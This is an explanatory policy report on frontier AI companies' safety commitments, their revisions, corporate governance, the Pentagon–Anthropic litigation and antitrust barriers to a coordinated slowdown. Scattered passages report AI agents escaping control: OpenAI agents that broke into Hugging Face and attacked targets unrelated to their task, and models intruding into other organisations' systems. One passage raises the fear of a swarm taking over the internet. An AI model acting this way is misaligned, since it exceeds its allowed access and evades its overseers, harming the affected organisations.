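The last row follows from the others, though the policy doesn't state it. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. A company with such a model will probably have close rivals whose safeguards it can't check, so the last row also describes the most likely situation.

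Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It calls the goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals". If it goes ahead with a risky model largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, it has to explain this in the report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve.

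Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause (Anthropic, 2026). The July 2026 version of its policy still includes the commitments that depend on competitors.

#### The case for the change

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem described earlier. The total risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if the careful developers stopped while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

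Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led work on the new one, gave further reasons. He thought the old policy would soon require security good enough to stop state-backed hackers. Achieving that in time would probably mean pausing development, perhaps for years, and he believed some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade governments to act. There may be a long period in which a developer can neither show that its model is safe nor convince anyone that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its latest model would help a novice make a weapon. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky said there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work because of such inconclusive evidence might look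 alarmist, and its competitors would carry on.

Another reason was the effect on Anthropic's own risk assessments. If staff concluded that a model had certain dangerous capabilities, the company might have to stop, at enormous cost. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Karnofsky on the "enormous amount of pressure" this created to find that models lacked those capabilities, though Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company penalized for an honest answer has a reason to avoid giving one, and removing the penalty could make its reports more truthful.

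The argument about careless rivals is strongest against a long pause. A careful developer that stays in the race may win it and prevent a disaster, as in the race model above, but one that stopped for years would have almost no chance of doing so. But a developer three months ahead could stop for two months and still be in front.

Any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and most developers probably do think so. This is Tan's "saviour premium" applied to companies. If they all reason this way, none will pause, even if each would have accepted a pause that also bound the others.

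#### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic's policy had always allowed revisions, and Karnofsky points out that it included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Anthropic didn't pass a limit it had announced and carry on. Still, Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

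Other people had reasons to take the promise seriously. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if safeguards weren't ready, and notes that frameworks of this kind became a basis for AI laws in California, New York and the EU. The revision also came only two weeks after Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said it was getting harder to be sure. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks, not an immediate pause, but higher thresholds were much more demanding.

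The revision was therefore a defensible correction, but it also broke the trust of people who had relied on the promise. The objections to pausing alone were just as strong in 2023, when the promise was helping Anthropic's reputation. The purpose of promising to hold back in a competitive industry is to keep the promise when competition makes that hard. If competition also justifies withdrawing the promise, outsiders can't rely on it when it matters.

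Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise openly was better than the alternatives. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises the company for giving up hard commitments but argues that officially breaking them now shows more integrity than silently breaking them later. Governments and the public at least know not to count on Anthropic to stop on its own.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to governments in Seoul to stop if it couldn't keep a model's risk below the thresholds Anthropic had set. That promise made no exception for careless rivals. Anthropic might argue that it can set its thresholds according to the risk its model adds to what rivals have already released. That may satisfy the wording, but the governments probably didn't understand the promise that way.

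California's 2025 law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which could have made the old promise enforceable. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher, writing about the findings of a watchdog called the Midas Project, describes it as much thinner than the scaling policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate compliance document in May, and said its main safety policy included practices that went beyond the law. With separate documents, a company can promise more than the law requires without giving regulators a way to enforce the extra promises.

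### What if a rival releases a dangerous model first?

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, saying it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that adjusting wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

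Suppose a rival releases a model without filters that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, while OpenAI is still working on filters for a similar model. OpenAI could argue that releasing its own model with weaker filters would add little risk, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can already use the rival's. It might be right, but a third company could then make the same argument. If a government later made the rival withdraw its model, the other two would still be available.

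Google DeepMind's exception was broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said it might not adopt the framework's protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't name a triggering event. The Index's reviewers concluded in 2026 that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause. They also criticised all the developers for reserving the option to relax their rules if competitors don't follow similar ones.

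OpenAI's clause at least keeps the original safeguards in force until a rival does something that outsiders can see. Anthropic promises to delay only when it has good evidence that no rival is close or that all of them are careful. In the coordination game above, holding back made sense only if the rival was likely enough to be cautious. Under its clause, OpenAI treats rivals as cautious by default. Requiring evidence first, as Anthropic does, is safer for the company but gives its rivals less reassurance.

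### Promises that companies kept

In Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish a frontier safety policy, and the number later grew to 20. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one, according to METR. Those 12 included the main American developers, and all of their policies described safeguards for releasing models and some form of accountability.

Anthropic kept several specific promises. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each future model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had judged that the policy didn't require one. By April it had met two goals from its new safety roadmap, including the launch of ambitious research projects on security.

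Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The second lapse is more serious because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought the risk was low. Outsiders might never have found out about either lapse if the company hadn't reported it.

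Safety policies can change what happens inside a company even if they can't make it stop development. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting round safeguards) without something like its scaling policy. The work needed cooperation from many departments, and the policy gave them a shared public goal. Karnofsky is an insider judging his own project, but his claim is plausible. It suggests that promises work better when they set a difficult but achievable task.

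The evidence on security is more mixed. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025 and met it, but only after changing a footnote that same month to make the standard easier. The standard had previously excluded only sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change excluded sophisticated insiders in general.

The Index gives OpenAI credit for extensive testing by outsiders, but OpenAI said that some of this testing finished only after many of its staff had started using the model. Testing before public release protects customers, but it does less to prevent harm from a model that is still inside the company, such as the harm OpenAI's escaped agents caused in the summer of 2026. The reviewers also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and that almost no company has a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

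### Promises that companies broke, and some too vague to break

Mistral and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its old name, Zhipu, promised to publish a safety policy by February 2025. The Index found in June 2026 that neither had done so. xAI published a draft on time, but it was largely placeholders, and the fuller version came six months late.

xAI then broke one of its own rules almost immediately. Its August 2025 policy said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. If the policy had no exception for coding models, this was a clear breach.

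Two other cases depend on how one reads the rules. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google at first said that its evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that it had run further ones, which it did not publish at the time. If those evaluations were thorough, Google may have kept its promise to test, but outsiders couldn't check.

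The same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI said its policy's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before release.

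Other promises are too vague to tell whether a company has broken them. In 2023 companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to invent a test. They looked for evidence that a company had such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, but the other 14 companies could argue that they had kept the promise in another way. Most frontier safety policies have a similar weakness, because they describe dangerous capabilities in words instead of setting measurable limits.

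Counting broken promises is a misleading way to compare companies when some set only vague limits, because breaches of those limits are harder to identify. xAI's breach is easy to identify because xAI had published a numerical limit, which most of its competitors avoided doing. Vague limits can still be sensible when nobody knows which tests will matter in a year.

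## What makes a company give way, and when has self-regulation held?

Competitive pressure on an AI company comes from customers who can switch, staff who can resign, investors who can sell, and governments that can stop buying. A company can also give way without outside pressure, because its own managers usually decide whether a model has crossed one of the company's limits.

### Money

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the board accused him of not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, Microsoft offered them jobs, and investors pressed hard for Altman's return. Four days after the firing, he was back, and most of the directors behind it were on their way out.

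An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the firing, so investors and staff did not overturn a safety decision. But a board that wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to contend with the same two groups.

Customers also react quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this poor growth and partly blames a period when rivals' models were more useful. If that is right, a company that holds back its best model for a few months can expect to lose a lot of business.

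Anthropic has also promised to spend money it has yet to earn. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, report that its October 2026 filing to go public revealed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. That is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate (author's own calculation). Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that develop better versions of themselves with little human help. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Its investors are therefore funding one of the capabilities that most worry safety researchers.

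Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, predicted in 2024 that companies would drop their safety policies once these became inconvenient. They argued that the investors and compute suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut their returns.

The best reply is that Anthropic could afford to wait. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion in hand when it filed. Its adjusted operating costs were about $15 billion in the third quarter, and at that rate it could have covered them for roughly two years without any revenue (author's own calculation), though the new leases will raise its costs. A short delay would threaten its place among the leaders rather than its survival, and that threat would be much smaller if the other leaders waited too.

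### Who could change Anthropic's course?

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which separate ownership from control.

| Who holds it | Class | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | T, a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | F, a single share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
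| Public investors and others | A | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Certain limited matters |
| Business partners, mainly Amazon and Google | N | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

An investor who wanted faster releases could not choose any of Anthropic's directors, even by buying every Class A share on the market. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they lose no money if its share price falls. If directors ignored a serious danger, the trust could replace them, and the new majority could replace the chief executive.

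But the trustees can't simply order Anthropic to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's scaling policy requires the trust's approval for some risky models, but that policy is voluntary. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required managers to leave such a decision to the board.

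The trust also has to fill its seats to hold a board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust was entitled to advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but the agreement governing the trust was not public.

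The trust also offers little protection against the founders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have been in their holding company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust's share of control has no end date. Its four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz considers them a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

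Supporters of founder control say it lets leaders plan for the long term instead of chasing each quarter's share price (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. By Lichtenberg's figures, they own about 10% of the company, so they would keep about 2% of its value and the same 50.1% of the vote (author's own calculation). The pledge leaves them less to gain personally from a reckless release, but it doesn't help if they sincerely believe that Anthropic must stay ahead to make AI safe.

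OpenAI faces a more direct check under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, which lets the safety committee of its controlling foundation halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. Ordinarily, though, Altman or a designated alternative makes the decision. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, although the committee's chair does not. The committee would be using its power against Altman, who returned as chief executive four days after being fired in 2023.

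### Companies as their own judges

Developers test their own models against thresholds they set themselves, and the dispute over Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think shows why that matters. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation. Gallagher took this as a sign that the update had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used a frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

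The case for letting developers judge themselves is that they understand their models best. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher also cites, argues that the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. But outsiders can apply a standard they didn't write. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give a team of outside evaluators, from a group such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's so they could check its practices and report incidents.

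Karpf doubts that this will work. Banks have supervisors in their offices too, but only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them may soon apply for jobs like theirs. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before its collapse in 2001. The comparison is a little unfair to evaluators who can publish what they find, since a company that threw them out would attract attention. But Anthropic can still end their access, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

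### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Hegseth gave Amodei three days on 24 February to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

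The government then did much more than end a contract. Between 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the ban on contractors as covering business "even if unrelated to the military". On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, but chose a rarely used supply-chain law.

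#### The government's argument

The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either banned purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to letting a supplier decide. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy. An elected government does have a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces may lawfully fight.

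Anthropic's ability to change a model's weights and built-in restrictions also raised a practical worry. After the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". But a commander can't check that during an operation, and people could die if a model refused an order.

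Although this is a good reason to buy from someone else, it is a poor reason to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude for its accounts.

#### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August the court set aside one designation, calling the government's record "slim" and finding that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

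The federal appeals court in Washington, which handled the other designation, refused in April to suspend it. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. On 25 September the court ruled for the government, two to one.

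The majority held that the broader of the two laws covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". It also reasoned that the lack of a kill switch wasn't decisive, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and the department can't keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about sabotage and deception, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

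The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so courts could lawfully reach different results on the two designations. The two courts disagree more directly about motive. The appeals court found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the September ruling stands and Claude remains excluded from the department's systems.

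#### What it means for safety promises

A government can therefore punish a company for a restriction it adopted voluntarily. The majority's reasoning may apply beyond these two bans. Under that reasoning, a developer that withdrew a model from military use because it proved dangerous would also be denying its function, and good intentions would be no defence.

Yet Anthropic kept both restrictions, and less than nine months later it raised $81.3 billion by going public, the most any company has raised that way, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A supplier that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

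### What pushes companies towards caution?

Anthropic's founders hoped for a race to the top in which rivals would copy one another's good practice, and to some extent they have. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published one five months after that. Competition wasn't the only cause, because governments then spread the practice further through the Seoul promises and new laws.

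Companies have also copied one another's retreats. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The evidence for a race to the top is mostly about practices that are easy for a company to adopt, such as publishing a policy, rather than rules that could stop a release.

A company's reputation for safety seems to have little effect on investors. xAI got an F in the 2026 AI Safety Index, yet its parent company, SpaceX, raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Those investors were also buying a rocket business, however. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If so, Anthropic did not expect caution to impress investors.

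Liability has changed what companies do in at least one area. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions. After more lawsuits and pressure from regulators, the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. Lawsuits can change a company's behavior when there is an identifiable victim and the company can pay. They are less useful against a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, because damages beyond what it can pay don't add to the deterrent. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

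Insurance could make developers pay every year for a distant risk, and charge careless ones more. There is little sign of this yet. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, which suggests they didn't know how to price the risk.

Employees have more power than most outsiders, since a frontier developer can't easily replace them. In 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Employees don't always push for caution, however. In 2023 OpenAI staff used the same power to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman, at a time when many of them were about to be able to sell their shares.

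### Nuclear plants and chemical factories

Older industries have tried self-regulation for long enough to show some results. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other operators. The teams grade the plant, and chief executives hear how their plants compare with others. A poor grade can also raise the operator's insurance premiums.

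Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the plants Rees describes, pressure from peers worked much better once the regulator had acted. The institute had complained about poor management there for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the top executives soon left.

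US reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but federal rules also became stricter after 1979, so it is hard to say how much. Its inspections could also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's lid.

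The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

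King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. No outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association had not expelled anyone for ignoring them, so a heavily polluting company could join for the reputation and change very little. Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants, but had fewer accidents. This may be because an explosion hurts the whole industry's reputation, while few people notice slightly higher emissions.

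| Condition | US nuclear operators | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator in the background | Could shut a plant | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Small fines in California, and no federal power to block a release |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong for accidents, weaker for pollution | Partial |
| Inspection by peers | Regular | None | One limited trial |
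| Sanctions | Poor grades, higher premiums, pressure on executives | Expulsion, which nobody used | None in the White House Accord |

AI companies share a reputation to some extent. After models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems, all six signatories of the Accord promised to guard against such intrusions. But a customer who loses faith in one developer can move to another, so one company's accident may help its rivals, whereas a nuclear operator could not expect to benefit from a meltdown elsewhere.

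Peer inspection is harder for AI companies to copy. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, which shows that rivals can cooperate on this, but letting a competitor's engineers examine how a company trains its next model would be a much bigger step. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they risked losing few customers by letting another operator's engineers inspect their plants. Frontier AI developers compete for the same customers, and antitrust law makes them wary of disciplining one another.

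The threat of regulation is weaker still. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its 2025 law. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026 (author's calculation). The EU has stronger powers over what companies sell in its market. The US federal government has asked AI companies to police themselves, and the heaviest penalty it has imposed on one was for refusing to remove two restrictions.

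## Can companies slow down together without a treaty?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work on frontier models in 2026, but the leading developers have not announced a shared limit on how fast they advance. In September, several of their leaders said they wanted to slow down, but US competition law made it risky for them to agree on how, and the president opposed the idea.

### The call to slow down

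In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building advanced AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI do what its makers intend, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

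Days later, on 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. First, progress had sped up drastically since about the summer because AI was helping to build its own successors. Second, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted as a devoted group, attacking targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

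Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could use the time well by 2026, and that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third step was agreements with rival states.

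Sam Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match the offer to evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". According to Trent, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed.

None of this created a legal duty. Anthropic committed to the first step, Altman promised to follow, and Musk promised nothing. Nobody committed to the second step, the one that would slow development. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a limit on the pace of development, but the companies had not set one.

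President Trump had pushed back by 16 September, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The White House Accord two weeks later included outside assessment but no limit on pace. Companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they could slow down together. The administration called this request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

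### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever the reason for them. They judge many other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

AI companies compete largely on how good their models are. If they all agree to improve them more slowly, customers may pay the same subscription for a worse product than competition would have given them. Such an agreement could violate antitrust law. In 1969 the US Justice Department brought an antitrust case accusing the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

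Good intentions may not do much to protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. A society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that antitrust law rests on the assumption that competition is good and that only Congress can make exceptions. The argument for pacing, that competition itself makes AI dangerous, is very similar.

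Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss certain safety issues. As Constantin describes it, governments would only have to allow these talks, not take part in them. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law.

The antitrust risk of slowing down together depends on what the companies do. They can share research on preventing accidents, or each decide alone to test a model for longer, at fairly low legal risk. Agreeing that nobody will start a training run before March is much riskier. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Companies can also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, because US courts generally protect joint petitions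 to government even when the result would reduce competition.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which they say makes paid AI subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages.

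Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. It also uses the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They argue that binding safety rules should come from governments, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*

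Damages could be large even if the harm to each customer is small. If a court found that a slowdown had cut the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 10% for a year, each subscriber would have lost $24 and could recover three times that, or $72. With 50 million subscribers, the total could reach $3.6 billion (author's calculation).

The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Several executives saying they like an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, especially when none of them named a limit, and courts do not infer a conspiracy just because companies behave alike. It helps the plaintiffs more that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. What they discussed would matter a great deal. The case was at an early stage in October. No court had certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic,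 OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*), so the four plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of other subscribers.

#### Exemption or guidance?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the competition authorities would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Others feared that Congress would write an exemption badly or that technology would soon make it obsolete. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes the experts anonymously and gives no count, so these are informed opinions rather than poll results.

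Several experts suggested business review letters. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This could work well for a shared testing standard. But a letter does not stop customers from suing, so it would not have protected the companies from a case like the one in California. Only Congress could remove that risk, which is a reason to take the request for an exemption more seriously than most of the experts did.

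One expert objected to letting officials weigh safety against competition at all, because they might then weigh any other social goal they liked. Another thought regulation in advance was needed instead, since developers had already shown that they do not put safety first. A law that directly limited training would also avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies would be following the law rather than agreeing on limits among themselves.

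#### Is it a cartel?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Trent thinks the word "frontier" sounds statesmanlike but serves to protect incumbents from competition. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) says the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. OpenAI did delay its own, saying it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued.

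The cartel theory's plausibility depends on which companies the limits would bind. A slowdown that applies only to the leaders lets everyone else catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a dominant position. Rules that also bind newcomers are more suspicious. If every developer had to pay for a resident team of evaluators, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up might not survive the cost. Exempting companies far from the frontier would answer much of this objection.

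Talks about safety can also give rivals commercially useful information. To agree on when to train their next models, companies would have to reveal their existing plans. Competitors could use those plans to time their own releases or set prices. An outside body could reduce this risk by collecting the plans and publishing only the resulting limit, but slower improvement would still harm customers.

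### What the companies did on their own

OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on 18 August, before Amodei's essay. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These pauses led to better safeguards, but the September one was a response to a failure, not a decision to slow down while everything seemed to be going well.

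On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The aim was to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it produced a new model every three months, that research would go without the latest model about 15% of the time (author's own calculation), though researchers could still use the previous one.

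Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay's length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so its staff can have better methods in January than they would have had in November. Other developers also continue their work.

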